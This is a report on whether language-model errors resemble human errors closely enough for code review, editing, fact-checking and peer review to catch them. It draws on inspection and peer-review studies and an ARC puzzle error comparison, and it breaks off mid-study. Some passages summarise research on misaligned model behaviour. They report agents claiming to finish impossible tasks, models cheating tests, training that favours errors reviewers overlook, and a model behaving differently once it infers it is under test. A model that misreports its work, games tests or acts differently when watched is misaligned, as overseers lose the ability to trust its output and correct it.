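# Whether language model errors resemble human errors closely enough for existing review practice to catch them

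## How code review, editing, fact-checking and peer review find human errors

Code review, editing, fact-checking and peer review, together called *review practice* in this report, are the established ways in which people check each other's work before anyone relies on it. They developed around the mistakes people make. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now write much of the code and prose that reaches reviewers. It is an open question whether their errors resemble human errors closely enough for the same practices to catch them. If the errors differ too much, work can pass review and still be wrong in ways that no reviewer thought to look for.

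The resemblance matters because reviewers cannot check everything. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) proposed a pace for checking systems software at IBM of 125 lines an hour for individual study, then 150 lines an hour in a group meeting. At that pace, a team of four would spend almost 18 person-hours on a 300-line change before correcting anything. A reviewer with one afternoon for that change, or for a 20-page report, reads some parts closely and skims the rest. Reviewers choose which parts to read closely by guessing where the author probably went wrong, and they base that guess on experience with human authors.

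### The four practices

Fagan's procedure, the *inspection*, is the most explicit form of code review. The inspectors first get an overview of the program (code inspections can skip this), and then each studies the material alone. In the meeting, a reader, usually the programmer responsible for the code, paraphrases it piece by piece so that the team covers all the logic and takes every branch at least once. The team records errors without trying to fix them. The programmer fixes them afterwards, and a moderator, preferably from an unrelated project, confirms each fix.

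Before the meeting, the inspectors study a ranked list of the error types found in recent inspections and a checklist of clues for spotting each type. One item, for example, is to check whether a branch tests for "on" when it should test for "off". Fagan's reason for the lists was that people "have to be taught or prompted to find errors effectively". To build them, a team inspects a representative piece of code, sorts the programmers' errors by type, origin, cause and clue, and revises the lists with experience.

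Most software teams have since dropped the meeting. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects* (Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues, 2014) describes the lighter procedure that replaced it. An author submits a change, often as a *pull request*, a proposal that reviewers see before anyone merges it into the project. The reviewers either accept the change or return it with comments for the author to rework, and this repeats until everyone is satisfied. Often only two people take part.

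Editing prose usually takes several passes. An editor reads the whole draft for structure and argument, and sends the author queries about passages that seem unclear or improbable. A copy editor then corrects the language line by line and checks that names, dates and figures are consistent throughout. A proofreader compares the final pages with the corrected copy.

A magazine fact-checker goes through a finished draft and marks every statement that could be true or false. The checker then compares each one with the writer's notes, recordings and sources, and often phones the people quoted or paraphrased. Outlets with less time typically check only names, numbers and anything that might be libellous.

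In peer review, a journal editor sends a manuscript to a few specialists, who comment on its methods and conclusions and recommend acceptance, revision or rejection. Reviewers have guidance on what to check for some kinds of paper. For medical trials, *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* covers random allocation, the similarity of the groups at the outset, and the loss of participants during follow-up. But *Why training and specialization is needed for peer review* calls peer review in general a vague and undefined process, and cites a survey in which 56% of reviewers said that guidance on how to review was lacking. The commentary *(Errors in statistical tests)3* points out that reviewers also seldom have the data or code behind an analysis, and would not have time to check them if they did.

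### What reviewers take for granted about the author

Reviewers in all four practices rely on usually unstated assumptions about authors. One is that authors make most of their errors near the limits of their knowledge. An experienced programmer seldom gets a simple loop wrong, so the reviewer reads it quickly and slows down where the code calls a library unfamiliar to the programmer. A statistician reviewing a clinician's paper focuses on the statistics. Fagan's inspections made use of a similar pattern, that each programmer is prone to particular types of error. Programmers learned which types these were within days of writing a program, and their later work usually improved.

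Reviewers also treat careless form as a sign of careless content. An editor who sees misspelled names or inconsistent units will suspect that the author was in a hurry and check the figures more carefully. Inferring careful content from careful form is riskier because of *surface plausibility*, the tendency of polished text to look correct whether or not it is. Form can also use up a reviewer's attention. Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, interviewed a senior developer at Microsoft who had seen quite a few reviews in which someone commented on formatting and missed a security problem.

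Readers normally assume that an author has at least seen the source cited in a footnote. They usually doubt whether the author understood it and whether it supports the claim. Human authors sometimes invent references, but reviewers regard that as fraud and do not routinely look for it.

Finally, reviewers believe that the author can explain their choices. In Fagan's meetings, errors were found while the programmer explained the work to the team. At Microsoft, Bacchelli and Bird found that reviewers went to ask the author in person 20% to 40% of the time, and that questions and answers about what a change meant were the second most common type of written comment. These conversations are informative because a human author usually had a reason for each choice and can recall it. A muddled answer also suggests that there may be an error.

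Even so, reviewers may not focus on the places where the errors are. Reviewers at Microsoft said they began with the files they already knew, a choice based on their own knowledge rather than the author's. Of the 873 programmers who answered the survey, 91% said that unfamiliar files took longer to review, and 82% said that people who knew the files gave different feedback, mostly deeper and more detailed. *Investigating Code Review Practices in Defective Files* (2015), a study of the Qt software framework, found that files with defects had received less rigorous review than clean ones. This is only a correlation, but it is consistent with bugs surviving where people read less carefully.

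### Selective and exhaustive checks

A *selective check* examines part of the work, and its success depends on guessing where the errors are. An *exhaustive check* applies one procedure to every item of some class, and it works whether a person or a machine made the error. *(Errors in statistical tests)3* discusses a published paper that gave a chi-square statistic, a measure of how far data depart from expectation, as 1.70 when the intended value was 1.07. A reviewer who reads for sense has no reason to question 1.70, but someone who recomputes every statistic in the paper will find the swapped digits.

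Automated software tests are exhaustive in this sense, as are proof checkers, which verify each step of a formal mathematical proof, and looking up every reference in a bibliography. But each method checks only the class of items it covers. A test suite covers the cases its writers thought of, so it still depends on their guesses about what to test. A proof checker confirms that a conclusion follows, but not that the formal statement means what its author intended. A reference may exist but have nothing to do with the sentence that cites it.

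Fagan's inspection is partly exhaustive and partly selective. The team reads every branch of the program but relies on a checklist of earlier mistakes to recognise errors. A review can therefore be selective in where people look and in what they look for. Of the four practices, magazine fact-checking is the closest to an exhaustive check, and ordinary peer review is probably the furthest from one.

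### How many human errors reviewers find

The *catch rate* of a review is the share of the errors in a piece of work that the review finds. Measuring it requires knowing how many errors there were. Researchers can add errors to a text deliberately, known as *seeded errors*, or count the errors that turn up after the review.

The best-known studies that plant errors in a paper to test its reviewers come from medical journals. Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses, and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the eight. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports changed that average.

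Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, ran a larger trial at the BMJ. They randomly assigned 607 reviewers to face-to-face training, a self-taught package or no training, and sent them all the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, before any training, and 2.71 and 3.0 in the later two, or between 29% and 33%. Training had little effect on how many they found. Cochrane, which pools medical evidence, similarly concluded from ten studies that training may slightly improve error detection.

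Individual reviewers varied widely around these averages. *Keep calm and carry on* gives a standard deviation of 1.9 errors for the first BMJ paper, and *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* reports that nearly a quarter of reviewers found at most one of nine inserted errors. Detection also varied by type of error. Reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. Over 60% of those who rejected a paper identified this flaw, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not reject it. Schroter and colleagues warned editors in particular about errors concerning the context of a study.

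A reviewer may report few errors because he or she stopped after finding enough to reject the paper. A participant in a BMJ experiment with eight inserted errors later wrote in a letter to Times Higher Education that he or she had listed three fatal flaws, called the paper unpublishable and offered to look further on request. Stopping early must explain some of the unreported errors, but it cannot explain most of them. In the study by Schroter and colleagues, reviewers who did not reject the papers found fewer errors than those who did, even though they did not have this reason to stop.

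Seeded errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones, but reviewers also do poorly on natural errors. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which peer reviewers identified a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials. The NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review* cites an editorial in which 260 readers missed 95% of the 39 discrepancies in one trial report. Published corrections cover only the missed errors that someone later notices. *Errata for trial publications are not uncommon, are frequently not trivial* found corrections for 24 of 127 trial articles, covering 38 errors, six of them major. One article had given the length of a study as 158 weeks instead of 216.

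Software inspection has far better reported results. In one of Fagan's cases, a business program of 4,439 statements at the insurer Aetna, design and code inspections found 38 errors per thousand statements. Unit testing and preparation for acceptance testing found 8 more per thousand, and the acceptance test and six months of use found none, so the inspections caught 82% of the total. In a systems-programming case, inspections found about two thirds of all errors reported during development. Fagan cautioned that such results would not represent every situation.

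Fagan's 82% and the medical studies' roughly 30% were measured too differently to show that programmers review better than doctors. Fagan's total includes only errors found within six months, so any that stayed hidden longer inflate his rate, whereas the medical researchers knew how many errors they had planted. Fagan also measured teams that had the program, its specifications and its author in the room, while the medical figures are for single reviewers with a manuscript. If each reviewer had an independent 30% chance of catching each error, two together would catch 1 − 0.7² = 51% and three would catch 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%. The real gain is probably smaller, because reviewers tend to find the same obvious errors and miss the same obscure ones.

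The standard studies of the lighter code review that most teams now use measure what kinds of problems reviewers find. They separate functional defects, which make a program misbehave, from maintainability problems, such as a misleading name or duplicated code. Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, classified everything that review teams agreed was a flaw in nine reviews at a company and 23 by students. Bacchelli and Bird classified comments from Microsoft's review tool. Beller and colleagues instead studied the changes that programmers made during review in two open-source projects, ConQAT and GROMACS. Of the more than 30 projects they examined that claimed to practise code review, only these two were suitable for a study of continuous, mandatory review.

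| Study | What it counted | Number | Functional share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mäntylä and Lassenius, company | Review findings | 388 | About 20% (23% without false positives) |
| Mäntylä and Lassenius, students | Review findings | 371 | 13% (15% without false positives) |
| Bacchelli and Bird | Review comments | 570 | 14% |
| Beller and colleagues, ConQAT, random tasks | Changes made | 892 | 19% |
| Beller and colleagues, ConQAT, latest tasks | Changes made | 361 | 25% |
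| Beller and colleagues, GROMACS | Changes made | 216 | 31% |

The ratio of maintainability problems to bugs varies a fair amount, though it is usually summarized as three to one. The Microsoft figure looks low partly because its total includes questions, explanations and other comments that don't concern flaws. Defects account for 78 of the 243 comments about either defects or code improvement, or about a third. Most of those 78 concerned small logic errors, and only five concerned security.

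These percentages don't measure the share of bugs that reviewers caught. Reviewers could produce a functional share of 20% by catching every bug in nearly clean code or by missing most of the bugs in bad code. The blog Entropic Thoughts makes this objection to treating the small number of bug comments as a failure of review. In the code that Mäntylä and Lassenius studied, developers had already tested their own work, which would have removed the more obvious bugs before review. The blog also cites a working estimate from the software literature that a reviewer finds about one defect every ten minutes in the first hour of the day, if they read fewer than 50 lines in each ten minutes. At that pace, the 300-line change would take at least an hour of undivided attention.

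### Kind, place and catch rate

The question of whether model errors are "like" human errors combines three questions that can have different answers. Fagan's inspection records contain a separate table for each.

*Resemblance in kind* means that model errors belong to the same types as human errors, in similar proportions. Fagan compared the mix of error types in a batch of modules with the usual mix. In one example, errors in the links between parts of a program made up 31% of the total, where 18% was normal. Managers took a difference that large as a sign that something in the process had changed. Such a shift also makes a checklist that ranks error types by past frequency a poor guide for inspectors.

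*Resemblance in place* means that model errors fall on the same questions, passages or tasks as human errors. Fagan ranked modules by errors per line so that a team could reinspect or rewrite the worst ones. A reviewer with limited time makes a similar ranking by instinct. If an author made only familiar types of mistake but scattered them through routine passages, that instinct would not lead the reviewer to them, even though the checklist already covered every type.

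The catch rate depends on the reviewers as much as on the errors. Fagan called it error detection efficiency and computed it as the errors an inspection found divided by all the errors present beforehand. Even if the kinds of errors and where they occur stay the same, the rate can fall if polished work makes reviewers less careful or if more work arrives than they can read. It is zero when nobody reviews the work, a real possibility for code from *agents*, language models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps. The rate can also stay steady when the errors are strange, if the checks are exhaustive and cover the class of items in which the errors occur.

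## The arguments that model errors do, or do not, resemble human errors

People who argue about whether models err like humans mostly rely on their own experience with the models or on how developers train them, and few have measured anything. They also tend to address different questions, because some compare the types of errors and others compare where the errors occur.

### The case for resemblance

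One argument that model errors resemble human errors is that language models learn from text and code that people wrote, so they should pick up people's habits, including the bad ones. Another is that older models made crude mistakes that no competent person would make, but these become rarer as models improve. The remaining errors are mostly errors of judgement, such as misreading what a client wanted or choosing a clumsy design. Human authors make these too, and reviewers have long experience with them.

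Andrej Karpathy, who formerly led AI at Tesla and worked as a researcher at OpenAI, wrote on X in January 2026 that his coding agents' simple syntax errors had given way to "subtle conceptual errors that a slightly sloppy, hasty junior dev might do" (The Decoder, *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*). He had just gone from writing about 80% of his code by hand to leaving about 80% of it to agents. He wrote that the agents built on wrong assumptions without checking them, and didn't ask for clarification or point out inconsistencies. They also wrote 1,000 lines where 100 would do, and cut the code down at once when he objected.

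Anyone who has reviewed a junior developer's code would recognise most of this list, including maintainability problems such as bloated designs and leftover dead code. But Karpathy was giving one programmer's impression of the kinds of errors models make, and he didn't describe where in a program they occur. He also didn't conclude that ordinary review would be enough, and he advised anyone using models on code that matters to "watch them like a hawk".

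Some writers dispute the comparison with a junior developer. *There is no skill in AI coding*, a blog post that reprints much of Karpathy's list, attributes the behaviour on it to an imaginary employee called Simon, who repeats the same mistakes however often his seniors correct him. Karpathy had similarly found that a few written instructions to the agent didn't stop the errors. Fagan's programmers, by contrast, soon learned from their own errors. The programmer Dan Luu wrote in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* that agents do things that would get a person fired immediately, although he continued to use them heavily.

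A model trained on human work won't necessarily make the errors people make. Published code and prose are mostly finished work, from which authors and editors have already removed many of the first mistakes. Developers also train coding models partly by rewarding results, such as passing a test, which can produce habits that no human author had. Comparing people and models on the same problems is a better way to tell whether their errors are alike than looking at where the training data came from.

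### Maintainers who rely on ordinary review

If model errors resemble human ones, existing review should catch them about as well as it catches human errors. Some open-source maintainers, who decide which changes a software project accepts, apply their existing standards to AI-written code. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *To Ban or not to Ban?*, studied the rules of 67 open-source projects and communities and classed 13 as "quality-first", meaning that they hold every contribution to the same standard, whatever tool the contributor used. The 13 include the data-transfer tool curl and Oh My Zsh, whose maintainers wrote that they were interested in accountability and did not want to police tools.

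Others have taken a similar position. The programmer Thomas Ptacek, quoted in Willison (2025), argued that developers have always been responsible for what they merge, with or without a language model. Linus Torvalds (2026), who leads development of the Linux kernel, wrote on its mailing list that he wanted the documentation to treat AI as "just a tool". He argued that people who submit careless AI-written patches won't disclose that they used AI, so rules aimed at them are pointless.

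These maintainers argue that whoever submits a change must answer for it, not that models err like people. That establishes who is responsible for a bug, but it doesn't make a reviewer any more likely to find it. Even Sasha Levin, a kernel developer who uses these tools, did not call ordinary review sufficient. *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development* (Corbet, 2025) reports Levin as saying that the kernel then accepted agent-made patches on the same terms as human ones, and that he was trying to work out what further requirements it should add.

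Of the 67 projects that Yang and colleagues studied, 40 accepted AI-assisted work only under special conditions, such as disclosure or proof of testing, and 14 had rules that were essentially prohibitions. The study included only projects that already had explicit AI rules, so these numbers don't show how common each approach is among projects in general. The OpenInfra Foundation's *AI policy* permits AI-written contributions on the condition that both the contributor and the reviewer follow extra checklists. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) found that 83.3% of 281 policies permitted or encouraged AI use. Half of the separate AI policy files in its sample had changed since their creation, in some cases to tighten quality controls.

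Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, comes closer to a general defence of human review of scientific research. Carlsmith argues that people have a fairly good record of evaluating normal science, where experiments or formal methods can test a claim, so they should be able to evaluate AI-made research of the same type as long as the models aren't deliberately deceiving them. Carlsmith is less hopeful about conceptual work, such as philosophy, where there is often nothing to test. A commenter on the essay objected that even in normal science, a reviewer can usually verify a gap that a model points out, but can't verify its assurance that nothing is missing. Carlsmith is optimistic because the claims can be tested, so the argument would still hold if the errors were very unlike human ones.

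### The case against resemblance

Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, accept that existing safeguards, such as copyediting, double-entry bookkeeping and counting instruments after surgery, could handle human-like errors. But they argue that language models don't err in the ways these safeguards were designed for.

They argue that human errors cluster at the edge of what a person knows. Someone who makes one mistake in calculus will probably make others, and will often answer "I don't know" to related questions. Model errors seem to occur at random and across all topics, so a model might be as likely to propose that cabbages eat goats as to get a calculus question wrong. Models also state their errors as confidently as they state the truth.

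Both differences would weaken selective checks but not exhaustive ones. An editor who finds a wrong date in a chapter on the Crimean War will go back over the other dates in that chapter. If errors don't cluster, the first wrong date is little help in finding the next, and the editor might make better use of the time elsewhere. Editors can also check the passages where an author admits doubt, but a uniformly confident text has none.

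Schneier and Sanders supported these claims with examples but gave no measurements. They also described several ways models err much as people do. Rewording a question can change a model's answer, just as it changes answers in an opinion poll. Models tend to guess familiar names, which may resemble people's habit of relying on whatever comes to mind first. Some models also lose track of the middle of a long document. Their case is therefore stronger on where errors occur, and on the lack of signs of doubt, than on the types of errors.

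In a June 2025 exchange on the Linux news site LWN, one reader wrote that only the correctness of a patch matters, and that reviews exist to check it. excors (2025), in *No disclosure for LLM-generated patch?*, replied that reviewers look for the errors that well-meaning humans make, which they know from years of debugging. A human, excors argued, wouldn't invent a whole programming interface and then write a neat, well-documented patch that calls it. Such an interface is a *fabrication*, something that a model presents as real but that does not exist. excors compared accepting model-generated patches to accepting patches from Jia Tan, the pseudonymous contributor behind a backdoor that affected the OpenSSH login software. Maintainers would ban him however carefully they planned to review his work, excors argued, because they know that review is fallible. The comparison is imperfect, since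 a saboteur chooses errors to get past reviewers and a model usually has no such aim.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, gives a reason why model errors might get past reviewers even without any such aim. The paper is about using AI agents to research whether other AI systems are safe. It makes two separate arguments that are easy to confuse.

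One argument that model errors differ from human errors is that agents will make "alien mistakes" because they work so differently from human minds. For example, an agent might write a test of whether a model is scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal) and save it as `scheming_test.py`. If the model under test can read the file name, it may infer that it is being tested and behave differently, which would spoil the result. A human researcher is unlikely to make this mistake, so a reviewer might check every line of the code without thinking about the file name. Bowkis and colleagues add that models can sometimes identify an author from subtle clues in a text, so information could also leak in ways that a human reviewer would never check.

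Renaming the file is quick, and any team that has made this mistake once can add it to a checklist. The argument is therefore strongest for mistakes nobody has seen before, and for fields where one undetected mistake can do great harm. Bowkis and colleagues believe AI safety is such a field, because developers may release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error in its safety assessment.

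Their other argument is that optimisation leaves models with errors that reviewers tend to miss. Developers train models partly on human approval, so training makes a type of error rarer if judges notice it. Output containing errors they overlook still earns approval, so those errors can remain and make up a growing share of the total. They can include very human mistakes, such as drawing a slightly stronger conclusion than the data allow, if judges rarely objected to them. Human researchers also write to please reviewers, but Bowkis and colleagues think that training pushes models further in that direction.

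How far this applies depends on the task. If an objective test determines the reward, a model gains nothing from an error that merely looks right to a person, although it may still find ways to cheat the test. Anthropic made this distinction in 2026 when it described its experiments with automated safety research, in which a benchmark, rather than a fallible human judge, scores the work. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many current errors are relatively easy to catch, but expect the problem to grow as agents take on work that is harder to verify.

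The optimisation argument also casts doubt on Schneier and Sanders's proposal to make model errors more human-like by using human feedback that penalises unintelligible mistakes more heavily. This would probably remove mistakes like the goat-eating cabbages, which reviewers catch easily, and leave the ones that seem reasonable. Their other suggestion, asking a model the same question repeatedly in different words, avoids this problem but only catches errors that change from one answer to the next.

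### What newer models have outgrown

Some claims from 2025 no longer fit the best models. Schneier and Sanders mentioned chatbots that told people to eat rocks, and warned that a model helping with a business problem might forget what money is, but the strongest models of late 2026 rarely fail so crudely. Karpathy said of agents in October 2025 that "they just don't work", and revised his view within three months.

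Crude errors persist in older models that people still use. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's observation that OpenAI's voice mode still gets very easy questions wrong, and explains that the mode runs on a much weaker model with a self-reported knowledge cutoff of April 2024. A reviewer who doesn't know which model wrote a text therefore can't rule out such mistakes.

Invented programming interfaces have also become less of a threat to code review, because many agents now run their code before submitting it. A call to a function that doesn't exist usually fails the first time it runs. An invented source in a report produces no error, so somebody has to look it up to catch it.

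The claim that models don't admit ignorance has held up better. In January 2026 Karpathy still complained that agents pressed on when confused, and in May Bowkis and colleagues cited a test in which a recent model sometimes reported finishing coding tasks that were impossible. They also noted that such failures seem to get worse as tasks get harder. This counts against the idea that errors are spread evenly, although the tasks that are hard for a model may not be the ones a reviewer would expect.

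In a comment under Schneier and Sanders's essay, Ray Dillinger warned against building too much on any description of model errors, because models trained two years later would make different mistakes in different proportions. Fagan's teams could revise their checklists gradually because programmers as a group changed slowly. A checklist for model errors might need revising with every major model release.

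### Whether the reviewer understands the work

A different view is that review depends on how well the reviewer understands the work, whether or not the errors resemble human ones. Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, points out that programmers working without AI usually fail to make a non-trivial change to unfamiliar code unless they understand it first. But a programmer reviewing an AI-written change that has already passed its automated tests can approve it without understanding it, while mistakenly believing that they do.

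Spinellis uses psychology to explain why this belief is so often mistaken. People with little skill in a task tend to overestimate their performance, which would put junior programmers most at risk. People also think they understand how things work in much more detail than they do. In the original study of this effect, students tried to explain devices such as sewing machines and can openers, and Spinellis suggests the same could apply to algorithms and software designs. Automation bias, the tendency to trust automated systems too much, may also lead a reviewer to accept a duplicated routine because the system proposed it, or to overlook a missing test because the system didn't mention it.

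The author of a human-written change had to pass this barrier before a colleague reviewed it. The colleague did not, and could be just as wrong about understanding the change as someone reviewing an agent's code. When an agent writes the change, the programmer who would have written it becomes its first reviewer. If that programmer only skims it, the next reviewer may be the first person who tries to understand it.

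Reviewers find some errors by asking contributors questions, which doesn't work if the contributor doesn't answer. Jonathan Corbet, who edits LWN and maintains the Linux kernel's documentation, described in a social media post a newcomer who submitted a large amount of machine-generated documentation and then didn't answer reviewers' questions. The kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* tell contributors to understand everything they submit and be ready to respond to comments. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which supports open-source projects, similarly warns in *Sustaining open source in the age of generative AI* (2026) that code that looks correct but that nobody can explain is a risk.

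Spinellis also argues that human mistakes have many causes, from lapses of attention to overconfidence, so a reviewer who thinks differently from the author can often spot them. Models, he says, generate probable text, which makes even their faulty code look right. This argument depends on a difference between human and model errors, whereas his argument about understanding would hold even if the errors were identical.

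*What Is Code Review For?* rejects the premise that review exists to catch bugs, whether a person or a model wrote the code. It recommends automated checks for model-written code and treats the review of human work mainly as a way to share knowledge. On that view, relying on reviewers to find bugs was a mistake even before models started writing code.

### The catch rate as a sum

A little arithmetic makes it easier to compare these arguments. Sort the errors in a body of work into types. For each type, let p be its share of all the errors and d the chance that a review detects an error of that type. The catch rate C is then the sum over all types:

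C = Σ p × d

Human and model work can differ in both p and d. Subtracting one catch rate from the other, and then adding and subtracting Σ p_model × d_human, gives:

C_human − C_model = Σ (p_human − p_model) × d_human + Σ p_model × (d_human − d_model)

The first sum is the difference in mix, which is zero if models make the same types of errors as humans in the same proportions. The second is the difference in detectability, which is zero if reviewers are as good at finding each type of error in model work as in human work.

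The following example uses invented figures to show how the formula works. At first, the chances of detecting an error are the same for human and model work.

| Error type | Human share | Model share | Chance of detection | Caught, human | Caught, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slips | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.480 | 0.160 |
| Logic errors | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.4 | 0.156 | 0.240 |
| Invented sources | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.020 |
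| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | | 0.637 | 0.420 |

Reviewers catch about 64% of the human errors and 42% of the model errors, and the whole gap of 21.7 percentage points comes from the different mix of error types. If polished presentation also lowered the chance of detecting the model's logic errors from 40% to 30%, the gap would grow by 6 points, because logic errors make up 60% of the model's errors. Reviewers would then catch about 36% of the model errors.

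Reviewers can also catch fewer errors when the writing is no more polished, if the errors turn up in unexpected places. Suppose reviewers find half of the logic errors in passages they read closely and a tenth of those in passages they skim. If three quarters of human logic errors are in the closely read passages, the overall chance of detection is 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.4. If only half of the model's logic errors are in those passages, the chance falls to 0.3. The lack of clustering that Schneier and Sanders describe would lower the catch rate in this way, even for a type of error that reviewers know well.

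The optimisation that Bowkis and colleagues describe can affect either sum, by favouring error types that reviewers tend to miss or making errors within a type harder to see. If Spinellis is right about understanding, the second sum can be large even when the first is zero.

Teams can also raise d for a single type of error. If somebody looks up every reference, and so detects all the invented sources, the model's figure rises from the original 0.42 to 0.60, while the human figure rises from 0.637 to 0.646. This check would close most of the gap even though the model would still make the same errors.

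The catch rate can fall even when fewer errors get past review. Reviewers miss about 36 of every 100 human errors in the proportions above. If all 60 slips were removed and the other 40 errors stayed the same, reviewers would miss only about 24, but the catch rate would drop from 64% to 39% because the easy errors would be gone. If models improve as the resemblance argument predicts, losing their crude errors and keeping the human-like ones, the catch rate for their errors should fall even though review works as well as before.

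### More work to review

The number of errors that get through review is N × (1 − C), where N is the number of errors in the work under review and C is the catch rate. If N rises, more errors get through even when the catch rate stays the same. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a team reviews 100 changes a month with an average of one error each and catches 63.7% of the errors. About 36 get through. If agents increase the number of changes to 300 a month, with the same error and catch rates, about 109 get through. Even if the agents made half as many errors per change, about 54 would get through.

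Keeping the catch rate constant would also take three times as many hours of review. Bowkis and colleagues, like excors, expect that reviewers will instead have to work faster and miss more. Yang and colleagues mention a 19,000-line pull request generated with an AI coding agent by a member of the technical committee of Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript. At Fagan's pace of 125 lines an hour, one inspector would need 152 hours to study it, or almost four working weeks.

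## The form of human and model mistakes on the same problems

The most direct way to test whether people and models make the same kinds of mistakes is to give them the same problems and compare their wrong answers. Researchers have mostly done this with puzzles and short questions, which are very different from a software change or a research paper, and the participants are usually students or people recruited online rather than professionals. But these problems have a single right answer, so researchers can collect thousands of errors without arguing over which answers are wrong.

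### Rebuilding wrong answers to grid puzzles

The most detailed comparison uses the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle typically shows two to five pairs of grids, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, filling in the answer cell by cell. In one puzzle, the rule is to colour every shape blue except the least common one, which becomes red. The most frequent wrong answer was to colour the rightmost shape red, which fits the first two examples but not the third.

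LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, turned mistakes like this one into short computer programs. They started with a program that solves the puzzle, written in a small language of 160 functions for handling grids. They showed a language model this program and one wrong answer, and asked it to change a few lines so that the program would produce the wrong answer instead. They collected 15 proposals for each wrong answer, with limits of two, four or eight changed lines, then ran the edited programs and kept only those whose output matched the wrong answer. For larger grids, a match could be off by up to two cells.

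The human answers came from an existing collection with more than 1,700 participants. The model answers came from Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, which both reason at length before answering. LeGris and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-120B at low, medium and high effort. They removed blank answers, copies of grids shown in the puzzle and answers within two cells of the correct one, because these were probably slips rather than wrong rules. That left 6,261 distinct human errors and 4,166 model errors. The edited programs reproduced 49% of the human wrong attempts and 51.5% to 62.8% of the models' wrong attempts, depending on the model and effort.

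People and models shared two habits, one of which was using rules that were too simple. On the puzzles with human-written solutions, the programs behind human errors were 19% shorter than the correct ones. The method tends to produce short programs, but when LeGris and colleagues applied it to correct answers, the programs were only 5% shorter. The models' error programs were also shorter than those for correct answers, by 12% for Qwen and up to 29% for GPT-OSS at low effort.

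The other habit was to settle on a rule that fits only some of the examples. The most common type of error was also the same for people and models. LeGris and colleagues call it attribute misselection, which means applying the right operation based on the wrong feature, as with the rightmost shape. It made up 45% of the reproduced human errors and between 43% and 64% of the models' errors. A language model assigned these labels, and they are only roughly reliable. In a test on 148 artificial errors of known type, the whole procedure identified the correct type at most 76% of the time.

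The results of LeGris and colleagues also show how the mix of errors changes with ability. The last three columns of the table below give shares of the reproduced errors on the same 400 puzzles.

| Solver | Accuracy | Wrong rule fits some examples | Wrong rule fits all examples | No recognisable type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25% | 15% | 1% | 33% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51% | 20% | 2% | 23% |
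| People | 60% | 22% | 2% | 22% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72% | 33% | 7% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81% | 34% | 7% | 10% |

People fall between the medium and high settings in every column, as they do in accuracy. On these measures, the model with the most human-like errors is the one about as good at the puzzles as people. The two stronger configurations outperform people, and their wrong rules account for more of the evidence than people's do. Failing on harder puzzles probably does not fully explain this, since a similar trend appeared on the 56 puzzles that people and every model configuration got wrong at least once.

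Unintended rules that fit every example are the hardest for a reviewer to catch. Checking such a rule against the examples would reveal no error, because it is a valid interpretation of them.

### Telling human errors from model errors

LeGris and colleagues also tested whether classifiers could tell human errors from model errors. For each rebuilt program, they counted how many more or fewer times it used each of the 160 functions than the correct program did, and gave these differences to three kinds of classifier. The score is the chance that, given one human error and one model error on the same puzzle, the classifier rates the model's error as more likely to have come from a model. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1.

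The scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.77 for the two configurations that were less accurate than people, and from 0.57 to 0.63, not reliably above chance, for the two that were more accurate. Even the successful classifiers relied on many weak clues. Between 10% and 16% of model errors involved adding arithmetic, such as doubling a number, compared with about 5% of human errors. People more often left out a single drawing or recolouring step.

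This is some evidence that better models make more human-like errors, but the classifiers had only 197 and 236 rebuilt errors to learn from for the two stronger configurations, compared with 714 and 991 for the weaker ones. A classifier with fewer examples usually does worse, and LeGris and colleagues warn against attributing the difference to the models' accuracy alone. A score near 0.5 means that the function counts don't separate human from model errors, but these counts ignore the order of a program's steps, and a fuller description might separate them.

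The other problem is that the method couldn't reproduce half of the errors. Its edits replace lines but never add them, so it will tend to miss rules more elaborate than the correct one. It may also miss answers that follow no coherent rule. If models make some very strange errors, most of those would be among the ones the method couldn't reproduce.

For the stronger models, the rebuilt errors are an even smaller part of the total. GPT-OSS at high effort gave 1,153 wrong responses, and 411 of them contained no valid grid because the model never finished or its answer was unreadable. After the other exclusions, the rebuilt programs account for 355 responses, or 31% of all the wrong ones. A reviewer would notice a missing answer at once, but might find it harder to recognise that a complete grid is wrong when no program could explain it.

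### Matching weak spots on everyday questions

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, compared 142 people with 46 models, from GPT-2 XL to GPT-5.2, on 433 questions about everyday cause and effect. In one question, the soup is on the table, someone turns on the stove, and the answerer has to choose whether the soup gets warmer or colder.

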